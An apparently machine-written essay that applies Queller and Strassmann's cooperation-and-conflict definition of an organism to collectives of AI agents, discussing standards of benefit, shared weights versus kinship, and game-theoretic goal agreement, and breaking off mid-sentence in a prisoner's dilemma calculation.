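# Measuring cooperation and internal conflict in groups of AI agents

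## Cooperation and conflict as two separate measures of an organism

In everyday use, an organism is a single living body, such as a whale, a redwood or a bacterium. It is hard to say what makes such a body one thing, since a whale consists of cells, and its cells descend from simpler units that once lived apart. The evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a group whose parts cooperate closely and conflict very little. They call this property organismality, and a group can have more or less of it.

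AI agents, programs that carry out instructions and act on their own, increasingly work in groups too. Members of a group can help one another, harm one another, or do neither. How closely the group resembles an organism in Queller and Strassmann's sense depends on how much its members help and harm one another, so judging the resemblance requires measuring both.

### The definition

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, noted that every organism originated as a group of simpler units, which now cooperate almost unanimously. They proposed this near-unanimity as the defining trait of an organism. Strassmann and Queller (2010), in *The social organism*, added the condition that no grouping above the organism may be as unified as the organism itself. Without this condition, each cell of a whale would count as an organism alongside the whale.

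*Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) defines an organism most plainly, as a group whose parts have many interactions that benefit both sides and very few that do harm. Interaction alone is not enough. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium* and its host affect each other's physiology in many ways, but nobody considers them one organism, because each has adaptations that thwart the other.

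Queller and Strassmann count behavior as cooperation only if each party has evolved to benefit its partners. This excludes behavior that only looks cooperative. For example, some ants seize the pupae of another species, and the captives grow up to work in a colony that runs quite smoothly. The captives' cooperative habits evolved for other reasons, and their captors exploit those habits. The condition is hard to apply to parts that have no evolutionary history.

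### Why conflict needs its own axis

Cooperation and conflict need separate measures because both can be high, or both low, at the same time. In a Rice University release, *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Strassmann says that "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict. It's absence of cooperation." For example, two animals might live side by side and ignore each other, while another two feed each other and also steal from each other. A single scale that subtracts harm from help would be simpler, but it could give both pairs the same middling score even though they behave very differently.

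With two axes the pairs come apart. Picture cooperation rising from bottom to top and conflict increasing from left to right. Queller and Strassmann, in *What is an organism?*, a set of lecture slides, name the four regions of this plane:

- **Organisms** (top left: much cooperation, little conflict). The cells of a whale or a mouse belong here, and so does a honeybee colony.
- **Societies** (top right: much cooperation, much conflict). A human city needs a great deal of cooperation to keep running but is, in the authors' words, "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism. Legumes and the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen also fall here.
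- **Simple groups** (bottom left: little of either). A clone of aphids has hardly any internal conflict, but its members do little for one another. Cattle egrets and buffalo are another case.
- **Competitors** (bottom right: little cooperation, much conflict). Lions and gazelles are the standard example.

The plane also shows two routes to organismality. A society can reach it by reducing conflict, which is how the slides describe honeybees, and a simple group can reach it by increasing cooperation, as happened with *Volvox*, an alga that forms colonies of cells. To make a group more organismal, someone would need to know whether it has too little cooperation or too much conflict, and a single score would not show this.

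The top left region allows for some conflict, since Queller and Strassmann require very little conflict rather than none. Even an ordinary body contains some genes that get into more than their fair share of the offspring, and others that copy themselves around the genome at the expense of the rest.

Two cases from the 2016 paper are harder to place. The marine isopod *Cymothoa exigua*, a small crustacean, settles in the mouth of a fish, causes the tongue to wither, and hooks itself to the stump. The fish seems to feed normally afterwards, as if the isopod were a replacement organ, but studies of farmed fish have recorded tissue damage, anaemia and stunted growth. The two animals also reproduce separately, so neither has much evolutionary stake in the other's offspring. Queller and Strassmann conclude that the isopod is a harmful parasite. They do not assign the pair to one of the four regions,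 but on that evidence it belongs near the competitors.

The biologists who first proposed the tongue replacement claimed only that once the tongue is gone, the fish is better off with the isopod than without it. That may well be true, but the fish is still worse off than a healthy one, so a measure of help is meaningless without a stated comparison.

The status of gut microbes is less clear. They digest food for their host, which sometimes suffers when its microbes are disturbed. But much of this benefit could be a by-product of the microbes' own metabolism rather than something that evolved to help the host. Most gut microbes do not pass from parent to offspring, and the mix of species can change quickly with diet, so selection is likely to favour each species' own reproduction. Queller and Strassmann list an animal with its gut microbes among the associations that are not organismal, but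 say that future research must find out how much cooperation and conflict such an association contains. Their classification therefore rests mainly on the absence of conditions that usually produce an organism, and the association's position on both axes remains uncertain.

### Potential and actual conflict

Members of a group can have reasons to fight and still not fight. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, explain this distinction using joint phenotypes, their term for traits or outcomes that two parties can both affect. For example, whether a cheetah catches an impala depends on both the cheetah's speed and the impala's turning. *Potential conflict* exists when natural selection should push the two parties to move the outcome in opposite directions. *Actual conflict* exists when they strive against each other.

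Two parties are in potential conflict over a joint phenotype $z$ at those values of $z$ where $\mathrm{cov}(w_1, z)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(w_2, z)$ have opposite signs. Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parties' fitnesses, roughly their success in reproducing. Where relatives are involved, fitness also includes effects on the relatives' reproduction. The covariance for a party is positive if that party does better as $z$ rises and negative if it does worse. If $z$ is the chance that a cheetah catches an impala, the covariance is positive for the cheetah and negative for the impala.

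Honeybees show that one kind of conflict can exist without the other. A queen mates with many males, so the workers in a colony are a mixture of full sisters and half-sisters. When the colony rears a new queen, each worker would pass on more of her genes if the new queen were her full sister, so the workers' interests diverge. Yet they don't fight over the choice, because a worker cannot tell which of her nestmates are full sisters. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes this as an informational constraint, which keeps the workers' conflict of interest from becoming physical.

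Besides ignorance, policing can also keep visible conflict in a colony low. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and *Multicellularity in animals* describes how other workers rapidly remove these eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points to a factor other than relatedness that helps explain such policing, the harm to the whole colony when workers reproduce. Relatedness alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much conflict an observer will see.

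The plane records actual cooperation and actual conflict. In their slides, Queller and Strassmann treat genetic similarity, interdependence and shared reproduction as ways to assess the potential for each. They regard these factors as explanations of behaviour, separate from the behaviour itself, so the definition can be applied by observing what organisms do. Two colonies at the same point on the plane may therefore be there for different reasons. If workers became able to recognise their full sisters, the potential conflict over queens would not change, but the actual conflict could rise sharply.

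Some things that look like conflict fall outside the 2018 definition. A faster cheetah may leave more offspring than a slower one without any conflict between them, unless they compete for the same prey. Queller and Strassmann also see no conflict when one gene pushes a trait past its best value and another gene brings it back, because selection favours the same value for both.

### Like parts and unlike parts

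Queller divides the groups that become organisms into two kinds. *Fraternal* groups consist of similar parts, such as the cells of a body or the bees of a colony. The parts are often interchangeable, and the initial advantage of joining is economy of scale. Kinship holds the group together. A body cell or a worker bee can give up reproduction entirely because its relatives pass on the same genes.

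*Egalitarian* groups consist of unlike parts, and their first advantage is division of labour. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. Aphids depend on *Buchnera*, a bacterium that makes amino acids missing from their diet, and neither can survive without the other. Because such partners are not kin, mutual dependence has to restrain conflict between them, and each must keep reproducing because the others cannot pass on its genes. The word "egalitarian" refers to this need for every partner to reproduce, not to equality of size or power.

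Mutual dependence does not remove all conflict. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through the mother, so a mitochondrion gains nothing from its host's male offspring. In many plants, mitochondrial mutations make the male parts sterile, and genes in the cell's nucleus have evolved to restore their fertility. The partnership counts as an organism because such conflicts stay small. Queller and Strassmann stress that keeping them small usually requires some mechanism of control as well as a shared fate.

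The definition drops a good deal that textbooks treat as essential. *Beyond society* names these traits as inessential:

- physical contiguity
- indivisibility
- clonality or high relatedness
- development from a single cell
- passing genes on together, in the short or the long term
- early separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body
- membership in the same species

The slides give counterexamples to most of these criteria for being an organism. Honeybees fly about separately. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium* forms a body when separate cells crawl together, rather than growing from one cell. The bobtail squid and its light-producing bacteria belong to different species and do not pass to the next generation together. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* calls this indifference to inheritance the most interesting aspect of the idea. Because the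 definition places so few requirements on what the parts are made of or where they came from, it will include some unusual candidates.

### Agents and collectives

Some of this literature mentions artificial systems. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) groups organisms with man-made machines as things that have a "complexity of purpose", and the National Academies' *Collective Behavior* (2015) lists robots and artificial life alongside genes and microbes in its discussion of cooperation. Neither passage claims that a group of machines is an organism.

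An *agent* is one running instance of an AI model, with its own instructions, its own context (the text and data it is working from) and some ability to act, such as editing a file or sending a message. Two instances of the same model are two agents. A *collective* is a set of agents whose actions affect one another's work. Instances that answer unrelated questions for different users are not a collective, even if they are identical.

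Three collectives serve as examples. In the first, copies of one model write a program together, each responsible for a different part. The copies are alike, and any of them could take over another's job, so they resemble a fraternal group. The mechanism differs, however, because kinship works through reproduction and the copies have no offspring.

The second is a team of different models working on one task, where one searches for material, another drafts a report and a third checks it. The members differ and have complementary skills, as in an egalitarian group. But if the report fails, the model that drafted it may be unaffected, whereas an aphid without *Buchnera* dies.

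In the third, agents bargain for different clients, one for a buyer and one for a seller. The price they settle on is very close to a joint phenotype, because both agents can move it and their clients gain from moving it in opposite directions. The potential for conflict is therefore built into the agents' instructions. Cooperation is also possible, since both clients may lose if the talks fail.

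Guessing from the agents' aims could badly misplace these three on the plane. It would put the copies near the organisms and the bargainers somewhere to the right. But copies with identical aims can spend an afternoon overwriting one another's changes, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can reach a good deal in two messages. The copies are not in conflict by the 2018 definition, since they all aim to produce the same program, but their overwriting still damages it.

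### The measurement problem

Biologists can often judge cooperation and conflict by looking. Queller and Strassmann remark that evolutionary biologists rarely define conflict, perhaps because it is so often obvious, as when a lion kills a zebra. It is obvious because biologists share an understanding of function and fitness, so they don't have to choose a standard for each case. For example, an isopod that damages a fish's gills harms the fish because gills are for breathing, and a bacterium that makes amino acids for an aphid helps it because amino acids let the aphid live and reproduce.

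Even in biology, assessing cooperation and conflict separately yields judgements more readily than numbers. The 2016 paper tabulates partnerships by whether the partners pass to the next generation together, what one does for the other, and whether something controls conflict. One kind of parasitic wasp carries a virus that helps it attack caterpillars, and the beewolf, another wasp, carries bacteria that protect its larvae from fungus. The entries for both partnerships record joint transmission, a service and controlled conflict, yet the first is in the table of organisms and the second is in the table of non-organisms. The virus has become part of the wasp's own DNA, which may be a good reason to separate the two, but the three columns do not capture that difference.

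In a related criticism, Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Contextual organismality* that the definition is good at finding new candidates but lacks the tools to study how the parts interact. They also criticize the usual practice of giving each group a single point on the plane, because a group's position can change with circumstances.

The formula for potential conflict requires a value for fitness, $w$, but AI agents have no fitness. Someone has to choose a *standard of benefit*, the goal or score used to decide whether an act helps or harms, and that choice can reverse the result. If the checker in the mixed team rejects a draft, the rejection is harmful when judged by the drafting agent's instruction to finish quickly, but helpful when judged by the quality of the report. When the seller's agent lowers its price, it helps the buyer and costs its own client money, but the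 two clients together may still be better off than if the negotiation had failed.

The puzzles from biology also arise with AI agents. A coding agent that repairs a fault it introduced an hour earlier is, like the isopod, useful only compared with the damage it has already done. If a rival tricks a bargaining agent into revealing its client's lowest acceptable price, the agent will look like a generous partner in the message record, much as the captive ants do. Two agents that never clash may have compatible goals, or they may not have noticed that their clients want the same thing and only one can have it.

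## Whether the criteria apply to parts that do not reproduce

Biologists define cooperation and conflict by their effects on reproduction, but an agent that writes code for an hour and then stops leaves no offspring. Agents may therefore be unable to cooperate or conflict at all in Queller and Strassmann's sense. If so, the problem is more than a missing value for $w$ in a formula, and a collective has no place on their plane.

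### The argument against transfer

The argument has three premises:

1. Conflict is a divergence of fitness interests, and cooperation is help that evolved because it benefited another.
2. Only things that reproduce and pass on their traits have fitness interests.
3. The agents in a collective do not reproduce.

If all three are true, agents can neither conflict nor cooperate in the biological sense, however friendly or hostile their messages look.

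Biologists do use the words in this restricted way. Bourke reserves "conflict" for cases where parties in a social group have different *inclusive fitness optima*. Inclusive fitness is fitness that also counts effects on relatives, and the optimum is the trait value that maximizes it. This definition excludes some things that people would ordinarily call conflict. For example, a body has to divide its resources between the cells that keep it alive and the cells that produce eggs or sperm. More for one kind leaves less for the other, but the cells are genetically identical, so the same division is best for all of them. Bourke calls this a trade-off, not a conflict.

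West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, similarly count a trait as cooperative only if it benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. They also study how things that once replicated on their own came to replicate only as part of a larger unit, a history that AI agents do not have.

Sterile workers have fitness interests even though they do not reproduce, because their relatives pass on genes they share. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) points out that even sterile workers can be in conflict over matters such as the colony's ratio of males to females.

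Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, worked out how far this goes. Their model contains many colonies, each with one queen and a number of workers that never reproduce. Selection can then act only between colonies, and the change it causes in the average genetic value of a trait is

$$\Delta p = \mathrm{cov}(w_i, p_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the expected fitness of colony $i$ and $p_i$ is its queen's genetic value for the trait. The workers' own genetic values do not appear in the formula, because no gene in the distant future will descend from a worker.

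The implications for the workers depend on whose genes control the colony's behaviour. If the queen's genes control it, her relatedness to the workers makes no difference. If the workers' genes control it, a gene that makes workers more useful can spread only if the queen also carries copies of it. In that case, any relatedness above zero is enough, but with none, selection could not produce a better colony even if one were possible. The result requires fully sterile workers and a single queen, and Twyman and Gardner say that biologists have described such colonies only in some stingless bees and ants.

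The premise should therefore be that a thing has fitness interests only if its traits can be passed to later generations, either through its own offspring or through relatives.

Agents do not meet this version of the criteria either. A coding agent leaves no descendants when it finishes, and its work does not help any relative reproduce more. The model behind it may stay in use, and its developers may build a successor, but neither usually depends on how this one agent treated its partners. The argument is therefore right that members of ordinary collectives do not cooperate or conflict in the literal biological sense. This leaves open whether the definition of an organism requires the literal sense.

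### Observed function and where it comes from

Queller and Strassmann give a reason to think that the criteria do not require parts that reproduce. They describe their definition as "in itself atheoretical". It rests on what the parts observably do, and selection theory is used afterwards to explain that behaviour. They contrast this with the idea of a Darwinian individual, a unit with the properties that selection needs to act on it. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, also takes their definition to concern how the parts actually behave. On this reading, a collective of agents could qualify by how its members behave, even if something other than natural selection explains that behaviour.

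A thought experiment in the 2016 paper supports the same conclusion. The ship of Theseus, a hero of Greek myth, had all its parts replaced over several decades. A common view is that it remained the same ship because it continued to work as one. Queller and Strassmann think this argument still has some force even if the new sail came from a tent and the new rudder from a plough, because what matters is the job a part does now.

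But the same paper defines an organism as a unit whose subunits "have evolved to be highly cooperative". It deliberately adds the requirement that each party must have evolved to benefit its partners, which rules out the captive ants. Without this requirement, the paper argues, an anglerfish and its prey would count as partners because the prey swims towards the lure, and so would a cuckoo chick and the small bird that wears itself out feeding it. The definition is therefore less free of theory than the paper claims.

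I think the amendment matters because it separates help that the helper is built to give from help that someone extracts by a trick or receives as a by-product. Biologists use evolutionary history to tell these apart in animals. There are other ways to do so for artefacts, since a rudder is for steering if somebody fitted it for that purpose. For agents, the counterpart of West and colleagues' requirement, which I call the *purpose condition*, is that an agent acts as it does at least partly because the act helps its partner. An agent that shares a file because its instructions are to support the team meets the condition, but an agent that shares it because a rival tricked it does not. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know about the agents' instructions and training, or to run an experiment in which the help stops being useful.

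Gardner and Grafen model a group as if it were a single agent trying to maximise something. The group has a set of possible strategies, a strategy that it actually uses, and an objective function that scores each strategy. They use expected reproductive success as the objective, but call this choice "largely arbitrary" because the idea of a purposeful group does not depend on it. For agents that do not reproduce, an analyst could use the quality of a program or a report instead. The formula for potential conflict can be adapted in the same way, by replacing the fitnesses $w_1$ and $w_2$ with the two agents' scores.

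The link between the score and the behaviour is harder to preserve when the parts do not reproduce. Gardner and Grafen tested for six correspondences between natural selection and maximisation. One is that if every group is already doing as well as possible, no rare genetic variant can spread. All six hold for groups of clones, four hold if something completely suppresses reproductive competition within the group, and none hold if genetically different members compete freely. Biologists still debate how to interpret these results, and *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding the correspondences, with different implications. Where the correspondences hold, a biologist who knows what raises fitness also knows which way selection will push. An analyst who picks a score for a group of AI agents has no such guarantee and needs separate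 evidence that something moves the agents towards raising it.

### Choosing a standard of benefit

There are at least five candidates to replace fitness, and they give different results even in simple cases. In one case, two copies of the same model bargain over a used machine. One copy's client will sell for anything above 60 dollars, and the other's will pay up to 100. In another case, two different models have a single shared goal, to write an accurate report.

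| Standard of benefit | Two copies that bargain | Two different models with one goal | What survives of the biological criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Potential conflict over the price, shared interest in a deal | No potential conflict over the report | Both axes, and the difference between potential and actual conflict |
| Training objective | Depends on whether training rewarded separate or joint success | Potential conflict if their training rewarded different things | The purpose condition, in its strictest form |
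| Model's elicited preferences | Little or none outside their roles | Potential conflict if their preferences differ | Potential conflict, if the preferences are stable |
| Collective's task | None over the price | None | The cooperation axis, and harm to the group |
| Retention or copying by developers | None if the model stays or goes as a whole | Potential conflict if only one will stay | A rough counterpart of selection |

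The goal in the prompt is the easiest standard to apply. At a price of 70 dollars, the buyer's client gains 30 dollars and the seller's client gains 10. Each further dollar on the price moves a dollar from the buyer's client to the seller's. The agents' goals therefore oppose each other at any price between 60 and 100 dollars, although both clients prefer a price in that range to no deal.

However, prompts have gaps, and agents don't always follow them. "Write an accurate report" doesn't settle whether another hour of checking is worth the delay, and two agents could decide that differently. Comparing two prompts also requires turning their words into rankings of outcomes, which is a task for measures of goal agreement. And an agent has a stake in its prompt only as a lawyer has a stake in a case, where the client is the one who gains or loses.

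The training objective is the score that developers used to train the model. It explains the model's behaviour, so it is closer than a prompt to what evolution supplies in animals. Copies of a model can conflict by this standard even though their training was identical. If the training rewarded each copy for the price it won for its own client, the copies would have the same objective in form but opposite interests in practice, like two firms that each maximise their own profit. They would have no conflict over the price if the training had rewarded the clients' total gain instead.

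The purpose condition becomes very demanding here. A model that was trained to help human users and now works with other agents is using habits it acquired for another reason, as the captive ants do. Only agents rewarded in training for helping their partners would clearly meet the condition. This seems too strict for most uses, since clear instructions can also give an act its purpose, but it is a good reason to record whether the members of a collective trained together.

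An investigator can elicit a model's own preferences by offering it pairs of outcomes and inferring a ranking from its choices. This may reveal differences that a shared prompt hides. For example, one report writer might rather leave a gap than include a doubtful figure, while the other would include the figure with a warning. Outside their roles, the bargaining copies should rank outcomes almost identically, so this standard would show little conflict between them even while they threatened to walk away from the deal. Inside their roles, they would probably state their clients' interests, which the prompt already specifies. Elicited preferences are therefore most useful as a supplement, and only if they stay stable when the wording changes and predict what the agent does.

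The collective's task gives every agent the same score. For the bargainers, that might be the clients' total gain, which is 40 dollars at any price between 60 and 100. The price then doesn't affect the score, and the agents can do harm only by delaying or wrecking the deal. Sharing a score rules out potential conflict between the members by definition, so this standard cannot measure it. The standard does suit measuring help and damage to the group as a whole.

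A good result for the group is weak evidence of cooperation. Gardner and Grafen discuss a similar measure they call group optimality, which is a group's fitness divided by the highest fitness it could have had. They warn that a trait can improve group optimality without having evolved for that purpose. A team of agents may likewise produce an excellent report because the subject was easy.

Being kept by developers looks like the closest equivalent to fitness for AI models. Developers keep some models, copy them widely, and retire others. Two copies of one model would usually be kept or retired together, because a developer decides about the model rather than each running instance. Two different models working toward the same goal could still be rivals if the customer plans to keep only one.

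Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes AI systems that persist without reproducing. Such a system can still accumulate modifications over time, because retraining preserves changes that improved its performance. Rainey calls this inheritance Lamarckian because the system passes on states it acquired during use. In his account, persistence favours durable and adaptable systems, whereas reproduction produces the parent–offspring lineages that let selection refine the traits of a composite.

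Mann proposes persistence as a goal in its own right. She describes a biological agent as a whole whose parts ultimately work to keep it going, as when cells die on schedule so that the body survives. This would fit a collective that runs for years and replaces its members as needed, but it fits poorly when a group exists to write one report and then dissolves.

Retention is also hard to use as a standard in practice, because one helpful message hardly changes a model's chance of being retained, and the agent that sends it may not be aiming at retention. The standard would apply better if developers copied whole teams, keeping the models and their prompts together, because the members would then share a future somewhat as an aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria do.

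For most purposes, the goals in the prompts seem the best standard for conflict between members, and the collective's task the best standard for help and harm to the group. An investigator should report the two results separately, because the bargaining pair scores high on conflict when judged by the goals in the prompts and low when judged by the collective's task. Training and retention are more useful for explaining the behaviour, much as selection theory is for Queller and Strassmann.

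### Why shared weights are not kinship

Copies of a model share all their weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Shared weights alone are not enough to conclude that the copies are clones or that they will cooperate as well as the cells of a body do.

Clones are indeed the best case for harmony in biology. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, predicts that altruism will spread when

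$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the fitness cost to the helper, $B$ is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is their relatedness. For clones $r = 1$, so selection favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. A blog post that shares its title with Strassmann and Queller's paper, *The social organism*, uses this to explain why the first many-celled bodies needed no special machinery to suppress competition between their cells. Even bodies are not perfectly clonal, since mutations can turn a line of cells cancerous, and in marmosets cells from different fertilised eggs mix early in development. Copies of a model have neither problem as long as their weights stay fixed.

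Hamilton's rule, $rB > C$, can fail for two agents with identical weights, even with a relatedness $r$ of 1. If one agent's help leads to no extra copies of the weights and prevents none, both $B$ and $C$ are zero. The rule then becomes $1 \times 0 > 0$, which is false. Relatedness only multiplies the benefit to reproduction, so it has no effect when that benefit is zero.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical interests. Although a liver cell and a nerve cell do very different work, the same outcomes are best for the inclusive fitness of both. But a prompt can change what counts as success for each copy of a model. The two bargaining copies have the same weights, yet one gains whatever the other loses on the price.

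Twyman and Gardner's model suggests a better comparison, because relatedness matters there as a connection between what workers do and what later generations inherit. For agents, the counterpart is any process by which their behaviour in a collective shapes later models, such as developers training the next version on records of good teamwork. This feedback doesn't depend on similar weights, since developers could train two unlike models on the record of their joint work or discard the records of two identical ones. To find out whether anything is likely to make a collective more cooperative over time, an investigator should look for this feedback before comparing weights.

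Some collectives may resemble the version of the model in which the queen's genes control everything. If one person writes every prompt and sets every permission, the agents are closer to an extension of that person's decisions than to workers with some control of their own, and their similarity to one another matters less. Twyman and Gardner include queen control to explore the logic, not as a realistic account of insect colonies, so the comparison is a weak basis for conclusions about AI agents.

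Shared weights may still affect how a group performs. Two copies will probably read an ambiguous instruction the same way, which could help them coordinate. They may also make the same mistake, which would make one copy a poor checker of the other's work. An experiment could test both effects, and neither requires the copies to have a common interest.

### Low conflict in parts that could not fight

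The gears of a clock work together closely and without conflict. If an organism does not need an evolutionary history, it is not obvious why a clock is not an organism. A similar objection applies to measuring conflict among AI agents, since a low level of conflict is trivial if the agents could not have conflicted.

Rainey gives several examples of useful parts that have no source of conflict with the whole. Peroxisomes are small structures that became essential to the metabolism of complex cells. They assemble from proteins encoded in the cell's nucleus and pass to the daughter cells when a cell divides. Unlike mitochondria, they have no DNA and no evolutionary interests of their own, so the cell needs no mechanism to restrain them. Language is a cultural example. Every child acquires a language and human societies depend on it, but it persists only because humans do. Hammers and ploughs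 are useful too, but people have to make new ones in each generation. Rainey considers the biological cases instructive but incomplete as analogues of the mergers that produced new kinds of organism.

A lack of potential conflict cannot disqualify something by itself, though, or the most familiar organisms would fail. Bourke argues that the first many-celled bodies had no potential conflict among their cells, because the cells were clones. He adds that this was possible only because earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes and competing organelles under control. Unlike a clock, a body can also develop potential conflict later, because one mutation can give a line of cells interests of its own. Controlling such mutations became important as larger bodies evolved.

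Low conflict is therefore informative if the parts could come to have different aims and have some means of harming one another. Both conditions matter because, as Gardner and Grafen show, a group can be unified in two ways. Its members can be clones, which have the same ultimate objective, or they can be policed, so that even if their objectives differ, they have no way to do well at the group's expense. A gear has no objective and no choice of action, so it would be better to leave a clock's position on the conflict axis undefined than to call it low.

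Unlike gears, most agents can choose among actions, and one sentence in a prompt can change their aims. The bargaining pair shows that copies of a model can conflict. If two copies of the same model write a program without conflict, this is therefore evidence about their instructions and circumstances. Some collectives are more like the clock. If each agent can write only to its own folder, the agents may do one another no harm whatever their goals are. A test without those controls would be needed to find out whether the agents' goals or the controls prevented harm.

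Rainey also considers how AI systems could come to have interests in the full biological sense. He is concerned with partnerships between humans and AI, and describes his analysis as speculative. He sets out three possibilities:

- **AI that persists but does not reproduce.** It could change the conditions in which humans evolve without forming a new individual with them. A marginal exception might arise if human reproduction came to depend on a particular system.
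- **AI that reproduces and evolves in its own lineages.** Its interests could diverge from those of humans, so a stable partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.
- **AI that humans inherit.** In Rainey's simplest example, society requires everyone to have an AI device and parents pass theirs on to their children. Humans and their devices could then vary and reproduce as units.

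Today's collectives of agents seem closest to the case of persistence without reproduction. Rainey's view that persistence alone does not complete a new individual leaves their organismality open, because he is asking what selection can act on, while Queller and Strassmann are asking how well the parts work together. But if AI systems did begin to reproduce and evolve, the third premise of the argument against transfer would no longer hold, and biologists could speak of conflict among them without changing the meaning of the word.

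### Help that does not divide into separate acts

Even with a standard of benefit, adding up helpful acts may be the wrong way to measure cooperation. *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions* (Birch, 2012) raises this problem for the research programme of Strassmann, Queller and Bourke. Biologists usually picture cooperation as one individual doing something that benefits another. In complex insect societies, however, many workers often contribute to one task, and the benefit arrives only when the task is complete.

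Suppose three agents search for material, draft a report and check it. The report is worth 90 points, or nothing if any of them fails. An equal division gives each agent 30 points even if one did most of the work. Crediting each agent with what the group would have lost without it gives each 90 points, for a total of 270, three times the report's value. Birch suggests weighting each share by the difference the contributor made, but leaves open whether Hamilton's rule would still work with benefits calculated this way.

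A count of helpful acts would also miss most of how the work is structured. In the termite *Hodotermes mossambicus*, some workers cut grass and others transport it, and cutting would bring no benefit by itself. Birch treats this as division of labour, which is a property of the task, whereas specialisation is a property of the workers. A group can have either without the other. For example, identical copies of a model can divide the work on a program without any of them being a specialist. Some tasks also need their steps done in the right order, and others need several workers to act at once, as when army ants retrieve prey together.

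The most awkward cases involve surplus workers. Complex societies often assign far more workers to a task than it needs, which protects the task if some of them fail. The same is true of bodies: a person can give away an eighth of their red blood cells in a routine donation without any significant ill effect. Birch shows why such a surplus is puzzling. Let $B$ be the benefit of completing the task, $c$ the cost of taking part, $n$ the size of the group, and $\gamma$ the fraction of the other members who take part. If $f$ gives the chance of success for any level of participation, the payoffs for a worker who participates and for one who free-rides are

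$$W_P = B\,f(\gamma + 1/n) - c, \qquad W_F = B\,f(\gamma).$$

When there are plenty of workers, one more makes almost no difference to $f$, so the free-rider does better whenever the cost is substantial. Kinship does not remove the puzzle, because $B$ already includes the benefits to relatives. Birch proposes that coercion, itself a product of kin selection, allowed such large surpluses to evolve.

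Agents may not need that explanation, since they can take part just because their instructions tell them to. What an agent gives up by taking part matters only if the chosen standard counts something against it, such as the computing time it uses. But measuring an agent's contribution by what the group would lose without it is still a problem. If ten agents search for the same fact and all find it, the group would lose nothing if any one of them were removed, so each would get no credit, even though the task would fail if all ten were removed.

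Birch also doubts whether the parts of a highly integrated group are still individuals that can give and receive benefits. Cells and worker insects can still be counted, and many can still reproduce in a limited way, but they have lost much of their ancestors' independence. The closer a group comes to being an organism, the harder it may be to say which part is helping which. AI agents with goals written into their prompts avoid some of this difficulty, because each agent keeps its own instructions however closely it works with the others. The difficulty returns if a coordinating agent rewrites those instructions at every step.

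Birch does not think that any of this refutes the programme, and he is optimistic about it, with reservations. Kin selection theory can hold without assuming one helper and one recipient. For a collective of agents, this means testing what members contribute to the whole task as well as counting helpful acts. An investigator could remove members one at a time and then in groups, and compare how well the rest perform.

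## Goal agreement between agents

Goal agreement is how similarly agents rank the possible outcomes. It measures potential conflict, so an investigator can assess it before the agents act. If a standard of benefit gives a payoff for each agent in each outcome, calculating goal agreement is mostly arithmetic. But few language-model agents have specified payoffs, and inferring their goals from what they say or do is much less reliable.

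### Common and opposed interests

Game theorists describe a two-player game with two tables of payoffs, $A$ for the first player and $B$ for the second, with an entry for every combination of choices. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any such game into two parts:

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

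A two-player game can be split into two parts. In the first, both players receive the same payoff, so their interests coincide. In the second, one player gains exactly what the other loses. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes that every game has only one such split.

When the two agents bargaining over a used machine agree on a price of $p$ dollars between 60 and 100, the selling agent's client gains $p - 60$ and the buying agent's client gains $100 - p$. The common part, which reflects the agents' shared interest in a deal, is 20 dollars each at any of these prices and zero if the talks fail. The opposed part, which reflects their conflict over the price, is $p - 80$ for the seller and $80 - p$ for the buyer.

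Kalai and Kalai also give an example in which only one player has a choice. That player can do nothing, which leaves both with nothing, or give up 1 dollar so that the other gains 3. A selfish player would do nothing. But if the players can pay each other, the other can hand over 2 dollars in return, and both end up with 1. Whether agents with a common interest cooperate can thus depend on whether they can compensate each other.

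The split requires both payoffs to be on one scale, such as money. *Game Harmony* (Zizzo, 2000) describes a game with payoffs of (4, 2), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Both players rank the outcomes identically, so they have no conflict over which outcome to aim for, but the opposed part is not zero because the first player always gets twice as much. If one agent were scored on tests passed and another on a reader's rating, the size of the opposed part would be arbitrary.

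Zizzo's own measure avoids this problem by using the correlation between the players' payoffs across the outcomes of the game. The correlation is 1 when the payoffs rise and fall together and −1 when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Changing the units of either payoff does not affect it. However, the correlation does not reflect how much is at stake. In the sacrifice example it is −1, the same as for a pure contest, even though the sacrifice creates 2 dollars of value. Where a common scale exists, both the split and the correlation are worth reporting.

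### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With the usual payoffs, the game looks like this:

| Choices | First player, $A$ | Second player, $B$ | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
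| Only the second defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only the first defects | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player's average payoff over the four outcomes is 2.25. The products of the two players' deviations from that average add up to −10.25, and each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75. The correlation is therefore $-10.25 / 14.75 \approx -0.69$.

The same number follows from the split. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as they do here, the correlation is

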